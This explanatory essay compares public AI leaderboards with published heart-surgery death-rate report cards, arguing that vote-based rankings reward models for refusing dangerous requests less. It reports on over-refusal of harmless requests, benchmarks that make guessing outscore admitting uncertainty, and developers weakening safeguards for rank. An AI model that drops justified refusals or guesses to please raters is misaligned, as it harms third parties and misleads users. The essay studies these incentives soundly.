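# Public AI leaderboards and the pressure to trade safety for ranking

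## What surgical report cards and AI leaderboards measure

A public AI leaderboard ranks AI models, mostly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by users' votes or test scores. Developers cite their rankings when they launch a model, and customers and investors read them. The best-known leaderboards record how often people preferred a model's answers or how often the answers were correct, but they don't measure harm. A model that declines a dangerous request, adds a warning or says it doesn't know can therefore rank below one that just answers, which gives a developer who wants the top place a reason to train its model to do these things less often.

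Outsiders can't easily see how far developers act on that reason, because developers publish little about why they train a model one way and not another. Medicine offers a longer record. Since the early 1990s, some American states have published tables, known as report cards, of death rates for named hospitals and surgeons who perform heart surgery. Researchers have spent three decades studying how the hospitals and surgeons responded.

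### Death rates for hospitals and surgeons

In a coronary bypass operation, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the patient's body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. Most patients survive. In the late 1980s New York's health commissioner noticed that death rates varied widely between hospitals, and the state's Department of Health began collecting data on every operation. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group whose own surgeons appear in the tables, the department gave the results to the New York Times in 1990 with the hospitals numbered instead of named, and the names came out the following day.

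The surgeons' own figures became public only after the newspaper Newsday sued under the state's freedom-of-information law. Newsday won in 1991 and printed the figures that December. Other papers ran league tables of hospitals and surgeons on their front pages. In 1992, a state agency, the Pennsylvania Health Care Cost Containment Council, issued a consumer guide to bypass surgery. It covered both hospitals and surgeons from the start and listed hospital charges alongside deaths.

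A raw death rate would punish any surgeon who takes on very sick patients, so both states adjust for how ill the patients were. New York publishes a figure called risk-adjusted mortality:

risk-adjusted mortality = (observed deaths ÷ expected deaths) × statewide death rate

The observed deaths are a count. The expected deaths come from a statistical model that the department fits to all the bypass patients in the state. For each patient, the hospital reports age, how well the heart pumps, earlier heart operations, kidney failure and other conditions. The department uses logistic regression (a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event) to measure how strongly each factor was associated with death across the state and to predict each patient's probability of dying. The sum of these probabilities over one surgeon's patients is the number of deaths expected if an average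 New York surgeon had operated on them.

An invented example shows how the adjustment works. Suppose the statewide death rate is 2.5%, and two surgeons each operate on 200 patients. The first surgeon's patients were sicker, and the model predicted eight deaths. Six died, so the adjusted rate is 6 ÷ 8 × 2.5%, or about 1.9%. The second surgeon's patients were healthier, and the model predicted 2.5 deaths. Four died, so the adjusted rate is 4 ÷ 2.5 × 2.5%, or 4%, which is more than twice the first surgeon's rate despite fewer deaths.

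Risk adjustment depends on the conditions that hospitals record. If a patient is frail in a way the form doesn't cover, the model underestimates the risk of death and the surgeon's results look worse than they should. Overstating a patient's conditions has the opposite effect.

Chance also affects surgeons' published death rates. A surgeon who operates on 200 patients, each with a 2% risk of dying, will lose four on average, but could easily lose two or six, which would give a published rate of 1% or 3%. Mount Sinai says that in any given year almost all the hospitals and surgeons in the published tables are statistically indistinguishable, that movement up and down the list is close to random, and that the results appear nearly three years after the operations. As a hospital group, Mount Sinai has its own reasons to play down hospital rankings, but the arithmetic supports its point about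 chance, at least for individual surgeons, who operate on far fewer people than a hospital does.

### Votes between anonymous answers

The most prominent AI leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Anyone can type a prompt on the site and receive answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor is then asked to decide "which answer best fits your needs", according to Arena's *How It Works*, and the site reveals the models' names after the vote. Arena calls each such comparison a battle, and its leaderboards are based on the votes from battles, according to *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. The company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports in *$100M in eight months* that visitors had cast more than 82 million of these votes by June 2026.

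Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because one model may have met weaker opponents than another. Arena instead estimates a Bradley–Terry score for each model, using a method that statisticians developed in the 1950s for paired comparisons of any kind. The idea is that every model has a single strength, and that the gap between two strengths determines how often one beats the other. On the scale Arena uses, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players, the formula is:

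probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) ÷ 400))

If one model scores 1,500 and another scores 1,400, the gap is 100, the power of ten comes to about 0.56, and the higher-scoring model should win 1 ÷ 1.56, or 64%, of their battles. With a gap of 20 points, it should win 53%. The predictions depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 50 points to every model's score would not change them.

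Arena calculates the scores with a logistic regression, which finds the set of scores that would have made the record of which models beat which most probable. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets a minimum of 1,000 votes before a model is listed, and most collect more. At exactly 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance could shift a score by about 20 points in either direction. Arena publishes these margins of error and shows which models are tied as a result, though headlines about first place seldom mention the margins.

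The regression can also correct for known biases. Arena cites this flexibility as one reason it chose the method, and uses it for style control, which corrects for the effect of an answer's length and formatting. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two more corrections from May 2026, when the company began to count votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary chats. Voters in those battles favoured the answer on the left, and also models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias.

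None of these corrections accounts for the consequences of an answer, because a vote records only which answer one person liked better. In *Chatbot Arena*, a poster presented in 2024, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues openly called "human satisfaction" the ultimate measure of a model. In their worked example, a user reads two answers, finds that one has misinterpreted the question and the other is correct and well organised, and clicks on the second. Satisfaction and quality go together for a question like that, but the method has no separate way of handling questions where users prefer the worse answer.

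### Test scores and working sessions

Other leaderboards use benchmarks instead of voters. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a typical benchmark as a set of sample prompts with correct answers, which a tester compares with the model's output. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, runs many benchmarks and combines the results into one index. A fixed answer key removes some of the weaknesses of voting, since charm and neat formatting don't raise a model's score on a mathematics problem. But if a test gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer, it introduces another weakness, because a model that guesses will on average outscore one that responds "I don't know."

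In June 2026 Arena opened a leaderboard that does not use paired votes. Agent Arena ranks models as agents on longer jobs, such as building a website or researching a market, in which they plan the steps, search the web, write files and run commands on a computer. The user works with one model throughout, sometimes over hundreds of exchanges, so there is no second answer to compare. Arena assigns a model to each session at random. Without random assignment, a model that attracted easier jobs or more patient users would look better than it is. Arena then measures how the session went and subtracts the result expected if all the models had taken an equal share of the work. The difference is the model's "net improvement" over the average.

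The ranking started with five measurements, or signals. As of November 2026 Arena averages four, with equal weight:

- task completion, meaning how often users confirm that the job is done;
- praise against complaint in what users write to the model;
- steerability, which concerns how well the model responds when a user corrects it;
- bash reliability, which concerns how often the model's own mistakes make a computer command fail.

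Arena has already had to fix two of these. Until the end of September, steerability measured only what happened after a user corrected the model. Arena acknowledged that a model that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to pass, while one that got the job right the first time earned no credit. The command-line signal had much the same fault, because it scored how quickly a model recovered from an error and gave no credit for error-free work. Arena rewrote both, and many models changed position on the command-line signal because the score's definition had changed, not their behaviour.

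Agent Arena uses four signals instead of a single vote. The command-line signal does not depend on the user's opinion, but the other three still depend on whether the user was pleased. Users are unlikely to mark a task as complete or praise the model after it declines their request, so the new method seems unlikely to score caution much more favorably than the old one. Since October 2026, Arena has also published a separate index that counts certain kinds of misconduct by agents, but those counts are not included in the four-signal score.

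### What a place is worth

Companies care about these tables because other people act on them. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* described Arena as the de facto public leaderboard for the most advanced language models, with influence over funding, product launches and publicity. A young company seeking investors can cite a place near the top as evidence that doesn't rely on its own word.

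The title of that piece also points to a conflict of interest. In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives model developers and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. When the company, then still called LMArena, raised $150 million in January 2026, it attributed the demand to AI laboratories' need for "actionable feedback on how to improve their models". Reuters reported a valuation of $1.7 billion. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of June sales were running at $100 million a year, more than three times the December figure. Customers pay for what they use and have not committed to recurring payments, so this revenue could disappear quickly. In October Arena announced a further $200 million from investors, at a valuation of $3.1 billion.

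Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. Its main defence is openness. Arena has published the code that computes the rankings and releases part of the data, so outsiders can check the calculation. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that a company could buy a better score, but it does less to address the concern that Arena's business influences what it chooses to count. Arena depends on developers for business, so it has little to gain from a headline ranking that would embarrass them. It also sells them information about what its users like, and those preferences decide the votes. New York's health department, by contrast, collects cases that hospitals must report by law, and it does not depend on selling hospitals advice about their scores.

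### Refusals, and what the two rankings leave out

Refusal, over-refusal and abstention are the behaviours most exposed to this pressure. A model refuses when it declines to do what a prompt asks. Models refuse for various reasons, including inability, as when someone asks a text-only model for a photograph. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request seems harmful, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent. Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, as when a programmer asks how to "kill" a frozen process and receives a lecture on violence. Abstention means saying "I don't know" instead of guessing.

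Users have good reason to vote against needless refusals, and it is useful for a leaderboard to discourage them. But the data don't distinguish those votes from votes against justified refusals. Arena records the preference of the person who typed the prompt. Someone who wanted help making a nerve agent would judge a refusal to be the worse answer, and the votes don't include the people who might later be hurt.

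Surgical report cards count deaths, but only among patients who had the operation. A person whom the surgeon turns away does not appear in the table, even if that person dies at home a month later. Declining a dangerous case therefore does not worsen a surgeon's published death rate and may protect it, so a surgeon under pressure has a reason to refuse too many patients. On a vote-based leaderboard, a model that declines a dangerous request has still taken part in a battle and can lose it. The leaderboard does not count harm, so a developer under pressure has a reason to let its model refuse too little.

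## How counting one outcome changes behaviour on the others

When people act on a published figure that covers only one part of a job, and the rest goes unrecorded, whoever does the job has a reason to favour the part that is counted. This can lead surgeons to turn away risky patients and AI developers to let their models answer risky requests. Economists worked out the consequences decades before the first AI leaderboard, mostly by studying how an employer should pay a worker whose job has several parts.

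### When an employer can measure only part of a job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop creative thinking and written expression in favour of the basic skills on the test. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece can produce more by taking less care over quality or the shared machines. Pay therefore affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work, an effect that earlier models left out because they included only one task.

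In a simplified version of their model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. The employer would like to reward the second task too, but has no measure of it. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the bonus that serves the employer best is:

best bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and d is the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour added to the measured one. Suppose an hour of test preparation is worth 10 to a school, an hour of other teaching is worth 8, and each added hour of preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching. The best bonus is then 10 − 0.5 × 8, or 6. If each added hour displaces a full hour of other teaching, and that hour is worth 12, the best bonus is −2, and the school would do better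 to discourage test preparation. If preparation makes the other lessons easier to teach, d is negative and the school should raise the bonus above 10.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and to be courteous and careful, but can measure only the finishing date. A job done without care is worthless. The builder is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and has no preference about how to divide it between speed and care. The best contract then contains no bonus for punctuality, because even a small one would lead the builder to put all the effort into speed. Few real builders are so indifferent, but the case explains why an employer might refuse to pay for something valuable and easy to measure.

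An employer who sees quality slipping can cut the bonus, but a leaderboard's operator has no similar control. The operator publishes the scores, and investors, customers and journalists decide how much to reward a higher one.

### What a contest for places adds

Leaderboards publish an order as well as scores, and the order creates an incentive of its own. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied a contest between two workers in which the winner receives one fixed prize and the loser a smaller one. The margin of victory makes no difference to the pay. Each worker's output depends partly on effort and partly on luck, and the reward for a little more effort is:

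reward for a little more effort = (winner's prize − loser's prize) × g

The factor g measures how likely a small gain is to change the ranking. It is high when the rivals are nearly level and luck plays a small part, and close to zero when one is far ahead. Lazear and Rosen used the model to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on promotion to president, although the promotion doesn't triple the person's skills. Their explanation is that the prospect of the higher salary makes all the vice-presidents work harder.

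Suppose ten AI models on a leaderboard are spaced two points apart. A developer who gains five points passes two rivals. If the next model is 30 points ahead, the same gain doesn't change the developer's rank. A developer rewarded only for its score would value the five points equally in both cases.

In Lazear and Rosen's contest, two equally able workers both put in extra effort, and each wins half the time. The employer gets the extra output, and for workers who don't mind risk, the contest is as efficient as paying for each unit produced. This depends on the contest counting everything the employer values. If two developers make their models less cautious by the same amount to win votes, neither overtakes the other, and the public bears the added harm from both.

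Evidence from hospitals suggests that a higher rank brings in money beyond the effect of the score behind it. *U.S. News & World Report* publishes both a quality score and a rank for hospital departments, so *Reacting to Rankings* (Pope, 2008) could separate the two. Moving up one place brought a department about 1% more non-emergency patients and revenue from Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older Americans. Gaining a place on a rival in the same state brought 6–7% more. The effect of rank remained about the same after Pope controlled for the score. Emergency patients, who have little time to choose, did not respond to rank, and neither did patients in the year before a change in rank appeared. It is therefore unlikely that hospitals were attracting patients simply because they had improved.

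Departments gained patients from the magazine's ranking, which mostly reflected reputation. A survey of doctors' opinions and the death rate were each supposed to count for a third of the score, but Pope found that the survey explained over 95% of the variation in scores and death rates explained less than 1%.

The value of a place on New York's surgical report cards is less clear. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) found that a hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, out of roughly 50, in the year after the state first marked it as having high mortality. A low-mortality mark brought no detectable gain. Other researchers found no shift of patients between hospitals. If Cutler and colleagues are right, heart surgeons have more to lose from a high-mortality mark than to gain from a low-mortality one.

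### A surgeon's choice over ten patients

A hypothetical surgeon has 200 cases, with four expected deaths and four observed, in a state where the average death rate is 2%. The surgeon's published rate is 4 ÷ 4 × 2%, or 2.00%. Ten very sick patients now need an operation, and each has a true risk of dying of 20%, so on average two will die. The table shows how the surgeon's rate changes with the risk that the state's formula assigns to these patients.

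| Surgeon's decision | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines all ten | 4 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 2.00% |
| Accepts, and the formula assigns 20% | 6 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 2.00% |
| Accepts, and the formula assigns 12% | 6 | 5.2 | 1.15 | 2.31% |
| Accepts, and the formula assigns the state average of 2% | 6 | 4.2 | 1.43 | 2.86% |

With a correct formula, accepting the patients doesn't worsen the surgeon's published rate on average. If the formula assigns them a 12% risk, the published rate rises by almost a sixth although the surgeon's skill hasn't changed. The last row is equivalent to publishing raw death rates, which *Assessing Quality in Interventional Practice* criticises for encouraging doctors to select very low-risk patients. If half of the ten patients would die without surgery, operating saves three lives on average, but it makes the surgeon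 look worse in the last two rows.

Even a carefully built formula can make an error this large. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* (McAllister, Ludman and colleagues, 2016) used more than 330,000 cases from England and Wales to predict deaths after a procedure that opens blocked heart arteries. The model left out how well the heart pumps, partly because hospitals had not recorded it for half the patients. By the paper's lower estimate, a poorly pumping heart roughly doubled the odds of death, which would raise a 12% risk to about 21%. The other conditions in the formula would account for some of that difference, so the typical error is smaller, but a doctor can see from a scan which patients it affects.

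In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) give three reasons why doctors might avoid sick patients despite risk adjustment. The first is that doctors know things about their patients that the database doesn't contain. Another is that weak surgeons may do nearly as well as strong ones on healthy patients, so a weak surgeon who takes only healthy patients is hard to identify.

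Surgeons' remaining reason to decline these patients is chance, which matters even when the formula is exactly right. If each of the ten patients has a 20% risk, there is about a one-in-eight chance that four or more will die. Four deaths would put the published rate at 8 ÷ 6 × 2%, or 2.67%. There is a similar chance that none will die, which would bring the rate down to 1.33%. A surgeon who expects a bad year to drive patients away but a good year to attract no new ones has a reason not to operate on the ten.

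Declining to operate on a high-risk patient isn't always bad for the patient. It may spare them a hopeless operation or send them to a more capable surgeon, as Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues note in *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (2017). Studies disagree about how often surgeons avoided high-risk patients.

### A developer's choice about caution

A developer deciding whether to make a model less cautious faces a similar calculation. Looking only at its own interest, it gains from the change when:

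w × Δs > c × ΔH

On the left, w is the value to the developer of one ranking point, and Δs is the number of points gained, which depends on how many votes a model loses by refusing. On the right, ΔH is the added harm to everyone, expressed in money, and c is the share of that cost the developer bears through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its reputation.

Suppose each leaderboard point is worth $200,000 to a developer, and a change to its model gains five points but causes $20 million of expected harm. The developer gains $1 million from the points. If it bears 2% of the harm, its expected cost is $400,000 and the change is profitable. If it bears 10%, its expected cost is $2 million and the change loses money. The break-even share is 5%. These figures are invented, but they show how a change can be profitable for a developer while costing society many times what the developer gains.

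The value of a point depends on how close rival models' scores are. If moving up one place is worth $400,000 and models sit two points apart, each point is worth $200,000 on average. If they sit 20 points apart, each point is worth only $20,000 on average, so the five points bring in $100,000 and the change is no longer profitable even at the 2% share. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to cut caution where scores are close together, even if the harm is the same everywhere.

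The inequality describes only what the developer gains, so some changes that satisfy it are good for everyone. For example, a developer that stops its model from refusing reasonable requests wins votes and adds almost no harm.

Whether a ranking encourages too much caution or too little depends on what goes into the score. Suppose the score adds *a* points for each unit of user approval and subtracts *b* points for each unit of harm. Making the model less cautious raises approval by ΔA and harm by ΔH, so Δs = a × ΔA − b × ΔH. Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives:

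w × a × ΔA > (c + w × b) × ΔH

On a leaderboard that counts only approval, *b* is zero, so the ranking does not penalise harm and only the developer's own share of it, *c*, discourages the developer from causing it. If *c* is small, the developer will accept a lot of harm for a few points. On a ranking that counts only harm, *a* is zero, so the left side is zero too, and relaxing the model never improves its position if doing so causes any harm. A developer could rise in that ranking by refusing thousands of harmless requests to prevent one bad answer.

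Surgical report cards resemble the harm-only ranking, because they count deaths after surgery and omit the benefit to patients who would have died without it. In 1913 the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman, an early advocate of publishing results, asked whether surgeons who thought too much about mortality would "fail to do desperate operations which we should do" (quoted by Shahian and colleagues). His example was removing the stomach to treat cancer. He thought a death rate as high as 50% was justifiable for that operation, but doubted that the reputation of any surgeon in private practice could survive such a rate.

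### What weakens the pressure

The inequality assumes that caution and ranking points compete. Often they do, but a developer that trains its model to distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones more accurately can reduce both harm and needless refusals. This is the case in the multitask model where d is negative, so a stronger reward for the measured task also helps the other one. But this training takes work, and a developer in a hurry may instead make the model refuse fewer requests of every kind.

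The calculation also leaves out conscience. According to *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), surgeons were recording their own results in the 1950s and 1960s, long before anyone published them, to improve their technique and help more patients survive. Cutler and colleagues allow that hospitals may respond to a bad report out of concern for patients as well as money. Some organisations even give up a ranking they benefit from. Marketplace's *High-ranking hospital system disengages from U.S. News listing* (2023) covered a hospital system whose representative did not want rankings to be a factor in its decisions, although a high place brings more patients and a stronger position in negotiating payments. But the builder in the example was willing to do careful work, and a small bonus still drew all the effort into speed. To resist the pressure,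 surgeons and developers have to value the unmeasured part of the work enough to give up some reward for it.

Liability raises c directly, by making the developer pay for more of the harm. Ownership has a similar effect in Holmstrom and Milgrom's account. A fast-food company typically pays managers of its own restaurants no sales bonus, and in their model such a bonus would tempt a manager to neglect the business's long-term value. A franchisee owns much of that value and has a reason to protect it, so the company can safely let the franchisee keep most of the sales revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that an owner may even become too cautious with the asset. A developer likewise owns its reputation and will protect it from harm that people can trace to its model. Harm that is slow to appear or hard to trace damages that reputation less and is harder to prove in court.

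Customers who want safe models also reduce the incentive to drop safeguards for votes, since a developer that does so may lose their business. How much this helps depends on which harms those customers care about. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website has good reason to reject a model that insults account holders or invents interest rates. It has much less reason to check whether the same model, used elsewhere, would help someone write malicious software.

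## How surgeons and hospitals avoided high-risk patients

Many heart surgeons and cardiologists have said in surveys that published death rates made them turn away very sick patients. It is harder to establish how many they turned away, because registers of operations leave those patients out. In August 2026, Leivaditis and colleagues judged risk avoidance to be the "most consistently documented" unintended consequence of public reporting in heart and chest surgery, but they did not formally grade the studies they drew on. Patient records support their judgement less well for bypass surgery than for percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube through an artery to the heart, widens the blockage with a balloon and usually leaves a small mesh tube, called a stent, to hold it open.

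### What surgeons told researchers

Cardiologists refer patients for bypass surgery and surgeons accept or decline them, so both groups know about refusals. *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) surveyed both groups in Pennsylvania after the state published its consumer guide. It found that 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Surgeons disliked the guide and had a motive to exaggerate its harms. The cardiologists' answers are stronger evidence because the guide did not grade them, although most of them distrusted it too.

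*Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack et al., 1999) describes an anonymous 1997 survey of all 150 heart surgeons in New York State, 104 of whom replied. Of the respondents, 62% said they had refused to operate on at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, primarily because of public reporting, yet 70% said their practice had not changed.

Both answers can be true if refusals were rare. About 64 surgeons admitted to refusing at least one patient, in a state where roughly 15,000 people a year had bypass surgery in the early 1990s. Shahian and colleagues note that many of these surgeons had refused more than one patient, and the 46 who didn't reply may have refused some as well. But even 200 refusals would barely change a statewide average, and some of those patients probably found another surgeon.

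Burack and colleagues also asked about aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. New York did not publish death rates for surgery to repair it, and surgeons refused a smaller share of these patients than of high-risk bypass patients. This is consistent with publication causing the refusals, but surgeons would probably have operated on more of the dissections anyway, because a tear close to the heart usually kills without surgery, while many bypass patients can have PCI or drugs instead.

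Refusals were more common among surgeons with less than ten years in practice and those with fewer than 100 cases a year. A surgeon with few cases has more to fear from a single death because it adds one percentage point to the raw death rate over 100 operations but only half a point over 200.

### Whether patients left New York

If New York's surgeons were refusing patients, some of those patients might have gone to other states. Omoigui and colleagues (1996), in *Outmigration for Coronary Bypass Surgery in an Era of Public Dissemination of Clinical Outcomes*, looked for them among 9,442 bypass operations performed from 1989 to 1993 at the Cleveland Clinic, a large heart centre in Ohio. The 482 operations on New Yorkers involved unusually ill patients. About 44% had already had open-heart surgery, compared with 21.5% of patients from Ohio and 37.4% of those from other states. Their death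 rate was 5.2%, compared with 2.9% for Ohioans and 3.1% for patients from other states. The clinic's American patients had shown no such differences between 1980 and 1988. The number of New Yorkers also rose, from about 61 a year in 1980–1988 to 96 a year in 1989–1993.

Mark Chassin and Edward Hannan, who had helped build New York's reporting system, disputed this interpretation. The first report appeared in December 1990, so the study included two years of patients whom the report cards could not have affected. The expected death rate of the New Yorkers in Cleveland changed little between those two years and the next three. These patients made up less than 1% of all New Yorkers who had bypass surgery in the period, and many came through referral arrangements much older than the report cards.

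National records suggest that the share of New Yorkers leaving the state for bypass surgery fell even as one hospital elsewhere gained patients from New York. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) used Medicare data to follow New Yorkers aged 65 and over wherever they had surgery. The share who went out of state fell from 12.5% in 1987 to 11.3% in 1992. Over the same years, the number of bypass operations on elderly New Yorkers rose by 57%, and those who had suffered a heart attack became more likely to have one. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York, compared with 19% nationwide.

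These results make a mass exodus of patients very unlikely. They are weaker evidence about the effect of report cards on individual surgeons, because Newsday did not print surgeons' names until December 1991 and the data end a year later. Bypass surgery was also spreading quickly nationwide, so access in New York could have improved even if surgeons there were turning some patients away.

### Whether surgeons operated on fewer sick patients

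*Assessment of Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Performance in New York* (Hannan et al., 1997) used the state's own register, which holds far more medical detail than Medicare's billing records. It counted patients as high-risk if their predicted death rate was at least 7.5%. Between 1990 and 1992, the number of high-risk patients who had bypass surgery rose 73%, from 804 to 1,391, while the number of low-risk patients rose only 11%. Some of the increase in high-risk patients may have come from hospitals recording more risk factors, since New York's surgeons named gaming of those factors as the system's greatest fault.

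Hannan and colleagues also tested whether operating on high-risk patients worsened surgeons' published mortality rates. Across 31 hospitals and 87 surgeons, risk-adjusted mortality was 2.94% for high-risk patients and 3.02% for other patients. For 41 of the 87 surgeons, including high-risk patients did not worsen the published rate. Under the state's formula, therefore, surgeons who took these patients were not systematically given worse rates.

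This test covers only patients who had surgery. If surgeons were turning away people who looked sicker than their forms suggested, the formula would fit the remaining patients well and the test would show no penalty. About half of the surgeons also had a worse rate when their high-risk patients were included, as expected from chance alone, and surgeons can't know in advance whether they will be in that half.

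To account for missing patients, Dranove and colleagues started with people who had had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, most people who survive the first hours go to the nearest suitable hospital regardless of any report card. Publication should therefore not change the mix of heart attack patients, even if it changes which of them have surgery. Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, covering about 1.8 million heart attack patients and 970,000 bypass patients. For each outcome, they subtracted the change in other states from the change in New York and Pennsylvania after publication, over the same years.

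They measured how ill patients were by how much Medicare had paid for their hospital care the year before. The table shows the average payments, adjusted for inflation.

| Patients | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Bypass, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
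| Heart attack, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Bypass patients in the two reporting states became healthier on average, but heart attack patients there did not. After controlling for differences between hospitals, Dranove and colleagues estimated that report cards had reduced the average severity of illness among bypass patients by 3.7–5.3%.

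The average severity of bypass patients' illness could fall either because surgeons turned sick people away or because they operated on more healthy people. The comparison with all other states fits the second explanation better. In that comparison, a heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6–0.9 percentage points, from a national average of 13.1%, and all of the increase went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. The chance for sicker patients hardly changed. In the comparison with only the three neighbouring states, however, it fell by almost one point, about a tenth of their usual rate of 9.1%. The study's strongest evidence of refusals therefore depends on which states are used for comparison.

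Sicker patients fared worse under either comparison. After the report cards were published, these patients' rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose about two percentage points, from 9.4%, and their rate of second heart attacks about half a point. The evidence on deaths was mixed. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in their first few years.

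Dranove and colleagues also found that sicker patients had fewer balloon procedures (PCI), even though New York did not begin publishing PCI results until 1995. They suggest that hospitals had become more cautious about invasive treatment in general. A balloon procedure that went wrong could also end in an emergency bypass, which did count in the published results. But something else may have changed in the two states, in which case report cards were not responsible for all of the harm.

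Critics have focused on the measure of illness, which is hospital spending in the previous year. It counts someone who spent a week in hospital with a broken hip as sicker than someone whose heart has been failing for months without a hospital stay. Most heart attack patients had no such spending, so the measure can't distinguish between them. This weakness alone would not explain why the two states diverged from the others just as the reports appeared, but it makes the size of the change uncertain.

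Later studies of bypass surgery mostly found no general shift towards healthier patients. In California, which began reporting in 2003, the expected death rate stayed at about 3.1% from 2003 to 2006. In north-west England, the share of high-risk patients rose from 15.4% before publication to 18.2% after it. Chou, Deily and Lu also found no sign that surgeons were choosing healthier patients when Pennsylvania began publishing its reports online, according to The Incidental Economist's *The unintended consequences of public reporting of mortality outcomes*.

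Some groups can lose access even when averages stay stable. Werner and colleagues (2005) compared New York with other states and found that, after the report cards, the gap in bypass rates widened by 2.0 percentage points between white and Black patients and by 3.4 points between white and Hispanic patients. One possible reason is that surgeons treated ethnicity as a sign of risks that the formula missed.

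### PCI and heart attack patients

New York's cardiologists described the same pressure as its surgeons. Narins and colleagues (2005) surveyed all the doctors named in the state's PCI reports for 1998 to 2000. Of those who replied, 79% agreed that publication had influenced whether they treated high-risk patients, and 83% thought that some patients who might benefit from PCI would not receive it because of publication. Narins and colleagues described scorecards as "not passive devices simply monitoring quality" (quoted in Robeznieks, 2005).

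The doctors surveyed had agreed that publication itself affected their decisions. This counts against one response to the survey, reported in HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, that the 79% reflected only doctors' everyday decisions that a procedure is too dangerous for a patient. In a later, more direct survey of cardiologists in New York and Massachusetts, almost two-thirds of those who replied said they had avoided PCI at least twice because a bad outcome might damage their published results (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019, *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*).

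For PCI, treatment records agree with these surveys much more closely than they do for bypass surgery. The best-known study, by Joynt and colleagues (2012), followed Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 2002 and 2010. It compared New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published PCI results, with seven states that did not. Waldo and colleagues (2015) similarly compared patients of all ages in New York and Massachusetts with those in six other north-eastern states. Apolito and colleagues (2008) looked only at patients in cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly can't pump enough blood to keep the organs working. Most of these patients die without treatment, and quickly reopening the blocked artery gives them the best chance of survival. The table shows the results as Shahian and colleagues summarised them.

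| Study | Patients | Odds of PCI in reporting states relative to other states |
|---|---|---|
| Joynt and colleagues | All heart attacks | 0.82 |
| Joynt and colleagues | Severe heart attacks, usually with a fully blocked artery | 0.73 |
| Joynt and colleagues | Shock or cardiac arrest | 0.79 |
| Waldo and colleagues | All heart attacks | 0.81 |
| Apolito and colleagues | Shock (New York only) | 0.51 |

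An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. If 40 out of 100 heart attack patients had PCI in the other states, an odds ratio of 0.82 would mean that about 35 out of 100 had it in the reporting states. All of these results are adjusted for differences between patients and are unlikely to be due to chance.

The reporting states might have differed from the others before reporting began. Joynt and colleagues checked this in Massachusetts, which began reporting partway through their data. Before then, heart attack patients there were about as likely to receive PCI as patients in non-reporting states. Afterwards, their estimated odds of receiving it were 0.81 times those in non-reporting states, but the margin of error ran from 0.47 to 1.38, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. In New York, PCI for shock patients became more common after the state stopped counting them, which also supports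 the conclusion that reporting discouraged the procedure.

Poor ratings appear to have made hospitals even more cautious. Between 2003 and 2010, Massachusetts identified four large PCI hospitals as having unusually high mortality. McCabe and colleagues (2013) found that the predicted risk of the patients they treated then fell by 18% relative to other hospitals. The drop was mainly among less urgent patients, whom hospitals can most easily decline or send elsewhere.

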